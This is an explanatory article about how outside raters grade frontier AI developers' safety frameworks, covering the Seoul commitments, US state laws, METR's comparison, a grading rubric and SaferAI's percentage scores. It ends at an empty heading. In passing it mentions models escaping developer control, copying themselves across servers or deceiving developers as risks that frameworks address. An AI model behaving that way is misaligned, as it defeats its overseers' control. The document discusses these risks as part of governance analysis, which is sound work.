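# External ratings, scorecards and trackers of AI developers' safety practice

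## What outside raters look at, and why they exist

External ratings of AI developers are outsiders' assessments of how these companies manage the risks of their most capable models. Developers are companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Since 2023, nonprofits, academics and individual researchers have published grades, percentages and lists of kept and broken promises. These raters have no power to inspect a developer, so they work mainly from what developers choose to publish. They are most concerned with severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

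### Frameworks, system cards and voluntary commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

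Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise that if a model proves capable of a specified dangerous thing, the developer will have a specified safeguard in place before going further. In version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which METR excerpts, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The threshold is specific enough to argue about, but the safeguard requirement is much less specific because OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

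*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, describes a stricter version that would leave less to judgment. The developer first states its risk tolerance, which is the greatest risk it will accept, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. It then pairs each measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for its safeguards, and explains why meeting that standard keeps the remaining risk below the tolerance. If it cannot meet the standard, it pauses development or deployment. The case for deciding this in advance is that some harms from AI might be irreversible or global, so developers may not be able to learn from accidents as the aviation and nuclear power industries could.

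A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, known risks and safeguards. It covers one model at one release, whereas a framework sets out what the developer promises to do for all future models. Raters disagree about how much credit to give for what a system card reports. In 2022, for instance, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of things to look for. Stelling and colleagues graded only frameworks because, if the current framework leaves out a practice like this, an outsider cannot tell whether it continues or was an experiment that ended.

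Most frameworks began as voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires. Developers have also made joint promises to governments, including a set to the White House in 2023 and a more detailed set in Seoul in 2024.

### What developers promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, as an international AI summit opened in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) runs well beyond the best-known American developers:

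- United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI
- Canada: Cohere
- France: Mistral AI
- South Korea: Naver, Samsung Electronics
- United Arab Emirates: G42, Technology Innovation Institute
- China: Zhipu AI

Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The full text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws and policies, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate mitigation, to explain how they chose those thresholds, and to describe what they would do if a model reached one. They would not develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risk below the threshold. They also promised to assign responsibility and resources for meeting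 these commitments, to report publicly on their progress, and to explain any change of approach.

The transparency promise has an exception for disclosures that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Still, the signatories accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The text sets no penalty and appoints no one to judge compliance. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted in the UK government's announcement that the commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Outside raters took on much of the work of judging them.

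Four more companies joined after the summit (01.AI, Magic, Minimax and NVIDIA), bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of them as having published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR's twelve also exclude IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

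That count dates from December 2025, but METR (2025) had already listed the same twelve in March. The twelve therefore published before or around the deadline, and no more followed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine developers with evidence up to June 2026, still records no published framework from Mistral or Zhipu, now Z.ai. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, never signed.

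### Why the wording now has legal weight

Lawmakers have since built on these texts. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Developers can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which obliges them to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and comply with a framework, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows fines of up to $1 million per violation,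 including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties from January 2027. Its text is slightly more demanding, since a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them (New York State Senate, 2026). Amendments cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what the act first allowed, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Its framework duty and the first American requirement for independent audits both start in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

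The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A few months earlier, it had warned that the California and New York laws could conflict with President Trump's executive order against state AI regulation (*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

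The state laws specify the topics a framework must cover and leave most of the substance to the developer. A developer that writes "we will" risks a fine if it doesn't follow through, while "we may consider" commits it to very little. Stelling and colleagues add that nobody yet knows what a court would treat as a violation. As a result, developers have a reason to write their frameworks more cautiously, and reading the texts closely has become more useful.

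### Comparisons, rubrics, ratings and trackers

One way outsiders use this material is descriptive comparison, which records what each document contains without grading it. METR's comparison, the main example, lists elements such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, and shows which developers include them. METR also says that its index of frameworks is not an endorsement of their substance.

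A rubric is a set of criteria with a description of what earns each grade. In 2024 Alaga and colleagues proposed a rubric with seven criteria, each graded from A to F, but did not apply it to any developer.

A rating is the score or grade someone gives developers after applying criteria to them. For example, SaferAI gives percentages for framework texts, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gives letter grades for a much wider range of conduct.

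A tracker records over time whether developers keep their commitments and how their policies change. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that one appeared after the Seoul deadline passed on 10 February 2025. Trackers are needed because a rating covers only the version of a framework that was graded, and developers revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them since February 2026. SaferAI's researchers graded version 2.2, and Anthropic released version 3.0 after their assessment had closed.

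These efforts accumulated quickly. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published its first Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023 and a second in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. That August, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. SaferAI issued its first ratings the same year. By March 2025 METR was comparing twelve frameworks. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher working alone, graded developers on a site called AI Lab Watch, last updated in September 2025. That month the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, published a report on developers' answers to the G7's voluntary reporting scheme. In July 2026 SaferAI updated its ratings, and the Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index, covering nine developers and 37 indicators.

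### Promises, practice and model behaviour

Outside raters may grade what a developer promises, what it does, or how its models behave. The Future of Life Institute's index covers all three in separate domains. Its Safety Frameworks domain covers published policy, Risk Assessment covers the tests a developer has run on its current models, and Current Harms includes the models' scores on safety benchmarks and how well their safeguards withstand attack. SaferAI's 2025 study grades only what developers promise.

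The distinction matters because a developer can do well on one of the three and poorly on another. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. xAI would still get credit for the commitment from a rater that grades promises, but would be marked down for the missing card by one that grades practice. Conversely, a developer with careful internal procedures but a thin public document will look worse than it is.

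Promises are the easiest of the three to grade in a way that others can check. Everyone can read the same words, and the SaferAI team published its reasoning for each of its 780 scores. But a developer could make a poor promise, such as a capability threshold set so high that a dangerous model would fall below it, and the SaferAI criteria would mostly reward the developer for having a threshold.

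What a developer does in practice is closer to what people want to know, but outsiders learn about it mostly from the developer. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. California's SB 53 gives that assumption some legal support by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework, but it does not help with things a developer never mentions.

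Anyone with access to a model can test its behaviour directly, but it is hard for tests to cover everything relevant. One of the institute's own reviewers called its Current Harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and a benchmark score for today's model is weak evidence about how a developer would handle a far more dangerous one.

### What public assessment might achieve

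Stelling and colleagues, building on a proposal by Alaga and colleagues, claim that assessing developers in public has four benefits. Because Stelling and colleagues are raters themselves and have an obvious stake in whether ratings are useful, these claims are best treated as hypotheses.

One claim is that when a developer commits to, say, hiring outside auditors, its rivals find it harder to argue that such a commitment is impractical or premature, and they gain a model to copy. If so, good practices should spread from one developer to others after raters draw attention to them. But until the developer carries out a written commitment, it is only modest evidence that the practice is feasible.

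The most important claim made for outside ratings is that concern for reputation makes developers improve. A bad grade might hurt recruitment or relations with regulators, and the SaferAI team cites earlier research suggesting that developers often respond to public evaluation when such things are at stake. In the same study, the team acknowledges that assessment may also encourage developers to make strong commitments mainly for show. Scores could rise in either case, so testing the claim requires evidence of what developers do as well as what they write.

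Detailed grading is also meant to help developers find gaps in their practice. The SaferAI study attaches a suggested improvement to every score, which is far more useful to a policy team than a general call for better governance. This approach assumes that developers fall short partly because they don't know what to fix. If the obstacle is cost or competition, more suggestions will not help much, and revised frameworks should reflect little of the raters' advice.

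Finally, other people might use the results. Regulators could look for gaps in the law, investors could judge their exposure to AI-related risks, businesses that build on a model could learn what liabilities they may inherit, and campaigners could press for rules where voluntary action is weak. Ratings could be useful in these ways even if no developer ever changed its behaviour because of a grade, but they must be accurate enough to act on. An investor who finds two raters ranking the same developers differently needs to know whether they measured different things or one of them made a mistake.

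## Comparing framework texts and proposing standards for grading them

The first such comparison was published before most developers had a safety framework. On 27 October 2023, ahead of an international AI safety summit, the UK government published a list of 42 recommended practices for frontier developers, in nine categories. Six developers released their safety policies the same day at the government's request. Four days later, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues published a rapid review that scored each developer against the list.

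Fifteen researchers, including specialists in AI alignment, regulation and forecasting, scored the developers. A developer got 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it "maybe" met and none for each it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked each score. The researchers then converted percentages to letter grades, from A for 90% or more to F for less than 50%.

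| Developer | Score | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Controls and audits of training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Had not yet published a safety framework |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Pointed to OpenAI's unfinished framework |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Had not yet published a safety framework |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting on models and sharing information |
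| Meta | 48% | F | Securing model weights and preventing misuse |

Anthropic scored highest, with 82% of the available points. The reviewers concluded that no company met more than 82% of the practices, but a developer that "maybe" met all 42 would have scored 50% without clearly meeting any. Every practice had the same weight. All six developers met the recommendation to conduct safety research, which made the reviewers suspect that the government had worded it too vaguely. None met the recommendation to prepare for worst-case misuse, for example by being able to withdraw a model quickly.

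Some of the lost points are weak evidence about safety. Anthropic scored badly on training data apparently because it thought the government was asking only about users' data. Meta's F is more contentious. It partly reflects a disagreement with the government about releasing model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. Meta favoured release, but a developer that releases its weights gives up many ways of preventing misuse. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues published their spreadsheet so that readers could substitute their own scores.

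### METR's comparison without scores

In the December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR sorts passages from twelve frameworks under nine headings. It quotes each developer's own words, usually with a page number, and sets them beside the matching passages of the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53. A summary table records which frameworks contain each element:

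| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
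| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Plans to update the framework | 12 | None |

Developers broadly agree on which risks to cover, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Fewer frameworks cover models that copy themselves across servers, manipulate people on a large scale or deceive their developers. Cohere is unusual in concentrating on risks to its business customers, such as malware and insecure code.

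The frameworks differ more on how much capability counts as dangerous. In version 2.2 of its policy, since replaced, Anthropic set one threshold at a model giving significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make and use weapons of mass destruction, and a higher one at substantial help to state weapons programmes. Microsoft has four levels for the same risk and rates a model "medium" if it gives an existing expert some help with a known threat. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists further differences, including how often developers test and how large a buffer they leave between test results and the danger threshold.

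A score based on METR's table would be misleading. Six developers (Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have all nine elements, but that doesn't mean their frameworks are equally good. For example, METR counts both Amazon and xAI as having the accountability element. Amazon promises that senior leaders will approve safeguards before it deploys a model with dangerous capabilities. xAI assigns people to own particular risks, but every response it lists to an imminent catastrophe is something it "may" do.

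METR describes its work as "descriptive, not prescriptive" and says the work does not represent METR's recommendations. It also warns readers against treating a gap between a framework and the law as a violation, since a developer might be outside the law's scope or keep its compliance documents elsewhere. OpenAI (2026), for example, published a separate document on legal requirements while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Grading frameworks would be awkward for METR in any case, because METR, then called ARC Evals, helped Anthropic write the first one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* (2024).

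### A rubric with seven criteria

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria for judging the quality of frameworks, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete. The criteria fall into three groups, which roughly match the three outcomes that developers accepted in Seoul: effective risk management, accountability and transparency.

| Group | Criterion | Indicators |
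|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness: would the framework keep risk acceptable if the developer followed it? | Credibility | Causal pathways from the measures to lower risk; empirical evidence; expert opinion |
| | Robustness to uncertainty | Safety margins; redundancies; stress testing; revisions |
| Adherence: will the developer follow it? | Feasibility | Difficulty; competence; resources |
| | Compliance | Ownership; incentives; monitoring; oversight |
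| | Empowerment of the staff responsible | Access to resources; autonomy |
| Assurance: can outsiders confirm both? | Transparency | Clarity; comprehensiveness; rationales |
| | External scrutiny | Expert review; audits of implementation |

A framework receives one of six grades on each criterion. An A means that the framework fully satisfies the criterion, that any further improvement would be marginal, and that the developer's effort is clearly in proportion to the stakes. A framework earns a B if it mostly satisfies the criterion and needs only minor improvement, a C if it satisfies the core aspects but has notable gaps, and a D if it satisfies the criterion only partially and needs major improvement. An E indicates minimal satisfaction and significant weaknesses, and an F indicates complete failure. The rubric doesn't specify whether effort or quality should decide the grade if, for example,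 a small developer works very hard but still produces a framework with major gaps.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to use the rubric. A survey of independent experts, ideally more than 20, requires the fewest resources. It shows the average grade on each criterion and how much the experts disagreed. In a Delphi study, the experts also see an anonymous summary of each other's reasons, discuss them in a workshop and may then change their grades. This can expose misunderstandings, but it takes longer and participants may defer to the most prominent expert. In an audit, graders review confidential documents and interview staff, if the developer cooperates.

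They say audits would be especially useful for four of the seven criteria: credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment. A public document can name the person responsible for safety, but it is poor evidence of whether that person can overrule the product team, so an outsider who grades empowerment from the text alone is relying mostly on the developer's own account.

The rubric has no weights and no overall grade. As Alaga and colleagues point out, a framework with an F on both credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it earned an A on everything else. For anyone who does want a total, they float a formula that multiplies the three groups:

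(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

Multiplication penalises a serious weakness much more than averaging does. Suppose one framework scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 out of 1 on the three groups, and another scores 0.6 on all of them. The uneven framework has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.60, but the lower product, 0.081 against 0.216. The weights in this formula don't change the ranking, because they multiply every developer's total by the same number. To make effectiveness count for more, a rater would have to raise its score to a power.

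### Earlier criteria and older standards

Titus, who wrote *Scaling AI Safely*, had proposed nine criteria earlier in 2024. Under these, a developer should:

1. cover the full range of catastrophic risks;
2. state how much risk it accepts, in terms of likelihood and severity;
3. define capability levels and risk thresholds, with numbers where possible;
4. describe its tests in detail;
5. commit in advance to safeguards for each threshold;
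6. choose safeguards that would actually work;
7. set up governance that makes it keep its commitments;
8. update the framework regularly;
9. publish most test results and methods for models above the lowest risk level.

Several of these criteria specify what a developer should write, which the rubric mostly does not. A developer can act on "state the risk you accept as a likelihood and a severity" more easily than on "be credible". Titus gave no grades but applied the criteria to the first frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI, and judged both to be better than nothing but too vague and not cautious enough. For example, OpenAI's original threshold for weapons referred to "meaningfully improved assistance", which reasonable people could interpret differently. Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly, and Titus thought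 this exception could undermine the rest of its commitments.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international standards. These standards include ISO 31000 on risk management, its adaptation to AI and a standard for medical devices.

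The largest gap they found concerns what a threshold means. Risk management standards base the criteria for acceptable risk on the likelihood and consequences of harm. Developers usually set thresholds by what a model can do, and seldom explain how a test result translates into likelihood or consequences. In aviation, catastrophic failures must be rarer than one per billion flight hours, or roughly one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Without such a common scale, it is unclear whether a developer's top level for biological weapons represents as much risk as its top level for automated AI research.

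The standards also require a process for discovering risks, including unfamiliar ones, whereas developers tend to start from a fixed list. But developers have introduced useful practices that general risk standards rarely contain, such as quick tests that trigger deeper ones and stress tests by outside parties. The AI standards predate general-purpose models, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. Ziosi and colleagues therefore recommend combining the standards with developers' practices.

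There are small signs of this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal document from May 2026, describes the company's approach as informed by the US government's AI Risk Management Framework and by ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation runs its processes. This is a much weaker claim than saying the approach meets those standards.

### One clause, two graders

A clause in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how much the rubric leaves to judgment. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) at every level of severity against "many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI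 must then have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk even during the model's development. Alaga and colleagues meant their rubric for whole frameworks, so the grades below only illustrate how graders might reason.

A generous grader could give the clause a B on transparency because it describes observable achievements and is far more specific than G42's initial threshold, which is that a model "could facilitate cybersecurity threats". A strict grader could give it a D because OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many" or what makes a system "hardened", and the clause contains no test with a pass mark. Both graders could cite the rubric, since its main question under transparency is whether outsiders can understand the commitment, but its comprehensiveness indicator requires enough detail for a third party to implement the framework independently.

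OpenAI's use of the clause in 2026 gives each of them some support. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra met the threshold. By 1 September it had decided that Astra did, so the clause was usable. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step" and omitted the requirement to cover all severity levels. OpenAI may only have been simplifying for a general audience, but an outsider can't tell which version its evaluators applied.

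The graders disagree on robustness for a different reason. The generous grader might give a B, seeing a safety margin in the lower "High" threshold, which triggers its own safeguards, and in OpenAI's promise to review the framework at least once a year. The strict grader gives an E, objecting that a model at the Critical threshold can already attack well-defended systems by itself, so the strongest safeguards become mandatory very late. Titus made a similar complaint about OpenAI's first framework, in which one Critical threshold described a model already able to escape the company's security. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also raises concerns about the cyber thresholds in version 2 and notes that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

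OpenAI's actions in August complicate this. While it was still unsure about Astra, it tightened security, paused internal work that fell short of the new requirements and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent. A grader who counts these steps as a safety margin would raise the grade, but one who reads only the text, as SaferAI's researchers did, would not. The rubric gives some support to both approaches, because robustness is a property of the framework, but one of its indicators is whether the company stress-tests the framework, which is a matter of practice. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) then announced Astra's release on 3 September with stronger protections, and graders could disagree about whether releasing it two days after the designation was too soon.

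A survey would average the B and the D on transparency into a C, which neither grader gave. A Delphi workshop would do better, because the graders would discover that they disagree about the standard for transparency and about what evidence counts for robustness. They may soon need to start again with a different clause. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August.

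### Broad criteria or a detailed checklist

A developer that receives a D for robustness doesn't learn whether to lower its thresholds, add a second kind of test or hire outsiders to attack its assumptions. Alaga and colleagues concede this, and also that different graders are likely to reach different results. They say the criteria are broad partly by design, because nobody yet knows exactly what a high-quality framework contains.

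Checklists are easier to apply consistently and act on. Two graders will almost always agree on whether a framework states a maximum probability of catastrophe, and a developer that fails this item knows what to add. The UK government's 42 practices were a checklist, and SaferAI later built a more detailed one with 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

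The usual objection to checklists is that they reward form. Titus wanted numerical thresholds but worried that developers would "check the boxes" and stop using their own judgment about when a model had become dangerous. A checklist also favours the practices its writers had in mind. For example, Alaga and colleagues imagine an ideal framework under which a developer trains no frontier model until it can formally verify that the model is safe. This framework could earn an A for credibility but would score badly on a checklist of tests and deployment safeguards that the developer had no reason to include.

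Which problem is worse depends on how much people know about the practice. Nobody seriously disputes that a framework should specify who is responsible for it, or that outsiders should review it, and a checklist handles such items well. There is much less agreement on whether a cyber threshold is low enough, so an expert has to judge it and show readers the reasons.

It is still unclear how much graders would disagree, because Alaga and colleagues graded only five hypothetical frameworks, as an illustration, and did not test whether real graders would reach similar results. Two more sentences of instructions, one on whether a third party must be able to run the test and one on whether the developer's conduct counts, would probably remove much of the disagreement over OpenAI's clause without turning the rubric into a checklist.

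## SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a Paris nonprofit, took the checklist approach further than the UK government had. Its researchers score safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and publish the results as percentages. Stelling and colleagues applied the criteria to the twelve frameworks developers published under the Seoul commitments. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

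### A benchmark from older industries

The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by SaferAI's founder Siméon Campos and colleagues. Campos and colleagues combined risk management practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking with newer ones from AI companies. As Stelling and colleagues summarise it, a developer has four jobs, and each became one dimension of the rating, worth 25% of the total:

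- Risk identification means listing known risks, searching for unknown ones, and working out step by step how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation means deciding how much risk is acceptable and turning that decision into measurable thresholds.
- Risk treatment means choosing safeguards, testing them and checking that they keep working after release.
- Risk governance means settling who decides, who can challenge the decision and who checks that staff carried it out.

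The second job depends on two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator measures how much danger there is, usually through a test of what the model can do. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. The developer sets a threshold for each and connects the thresholds with an if-then rule.

Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1% chance per year that its model causes more than $500 million of economic damage. It might then require that if a model can complete half of a set of professional-level hacking tasks (the key risk indicator), attackers get past its safeguards in fewer than 1% of attempts (the key control indicator). The hacking threshold is invented, but SaferAI uses the other figures as examples.

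The hard part is explaining why the rule keeps the risk within the tolerance. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer would therefore need to estimate how many people will try, how often, and how much damage one success would do.

No developer has a complete pair of this kind. OpenAI comes closest on the risk side. Its threshold for AI self-improvement includes making a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. On the control side, no developer scores above 10% for setting numerical standards for its misuse safeguards.

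### How a clause becomes a score

Each criterion has a short checklist, and a framework receives one of seven scores on it:

| Score | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the practice |
| 10% | A bare mention with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some relevant information, but sparse |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
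| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller at the two ends because SaferAI thinks distinguishing a bare mention from no mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling frameworks.

One criterion is that the developer defines its risk tolerance, at least in words. The checklist requires a clear statement of the most risk the developer will accept in each area, which can be a scenario or a quantity, such as a number of deaths for biological weapons or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks. Meta scores 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent, including widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI scores 50% because it gives a threshold for misuse but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind scores 10% for referring to an undefined "heightened risk of severe harm".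 A stricter grader might have given Meta less, since a list of outcomes to prevent is not quite a statement of how much risk Meta accepts.

The weights for this part of the rating appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which reproduces SaferAI's July 2025 scores for five developers. They make it possible to follow one piece of OpenAI's score all the way up:

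1. OpenAI gets 50% for defining a tolerance in words, 10% for expressing it partly in numbers and 0% for expressing it fully in numbers. These count equally, so the average is 20%.
2. That average makes up 80% of the score for setting a tolerance. The other 20% is for the process of choosing one, on which OpenAI gets nothing. The result is 16%.
3. Setting a tolerance is worth 35% of risk analysis and evaluation, so OpenAI earns 5.6 percentage points in that dimension.
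4. The dimension is worth a quarter of the total, so OpenAI gains 1.4 points overall.

A developer that did everything SaferAI wants on risk tolerance would gain almost 9 points overall, which is half the median developer's entire score.

SaferAI gives lower scores for discretionary language such as "we may consider", because it thinks outsiders should be able to tell from a framework what the developer will do. On some criteria, a developer can make up for this by having outsiders check its actual practice. Where a developer could reach the same goal in two ways, such as running rigorous tests itself or commissioning them, SaferAI uses the higher of the two scores.

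The rule on discretionary language is not always easy to see in the scores. On halting development when safeguards fall short, OpenAI gets 50% for its commitment to "halt further development" at its Critical thresholds. xAI also gets 50% for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", which Stelling and colleagues themselves call heavily hedged. OpenAI loses points for not addressing the withdrawal of models it has already released, but if the rule were applied literally, the two scores should still differ.

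In the first round, one researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score for consistency between developers. They discussed differences until few remained, which probably made the final scores more consistent but prevents readers from seeing how far apart the scorers were at the start. Readers can still check the reasoning in the published explanations, which run to more than 100,000 words.

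### Twelve developers, none above 34%

| Developer | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
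| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the four dimension scores. For Anthropic, that is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34.25, which rounds to 34%.

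Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends on how the four dimensions are weighted. OpenAI scores higher on identification and analysis, while Anthropic is far ahead on governance. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total, and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. The gap between these two and most of the others depends much less on the weights, since both score above the median in every dimension. Small differences lower in the ranking, such as Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind, mean very little.

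The peer ceiling is the score a developer would get by matching the best result any developer achieved on each criterion. It averages (47 + 28 + 54 + 75) ÷ 4 = 51%, nearly three times the median. Stelling and colleagues use it to argue that stronger frameworks are feasible, because each commitment behind that 51% is already in at least one developer's framework.

This is a useful answer to a developer that calls the criteria unrealistic, but for 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the team treats as leading in capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, scored highest on risk committees and external audits. The leading developers may have something to learn from these companies. Or, as the team acknowledges, companies with less capable models may find it easier to make ambitious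 promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

The published ceiling of 28% for risk analysis and evaluation also looks wrong. OpenAI itself scores 28% in that dimension, so the ceiling would be right only if no developer beat OpenAI on any criterion in it. But Meta scores 22% on setting a risk tolerance, against OpenAI's 16%, and G42 scores 90% for describing the security that dangerous models require, against OpenAI's 10%. With the July 2025 weights, replacing OpenAI's score on risk tolerance with Meta's would be enough to raise OpenAI's score in the dimension to 30%. The true ceiling for the dimension must therefore be higher than 28%, and the overall ceiling higher than 51%.

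That matters for one of the paper's main interpretations. The gap between median and ceiling is 55 points for governance but only 11 for risk analysis. The team suggests that developers have an adoption problem in governance, where good practices exist but few use them, and an innovation problem in risk analysis, where good practices may not exist yet. The distinction is plausible, but the 11-point gap is poor evidence for it. Better evidence is that no developer expresses its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity.

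The paper has other apparent editing errors. For example, its discussion gives G42 a governance score of 42%, while its results table gives 38%. These discrepancies are too small to change the overall findings.

### The weakest parts of the frameworks

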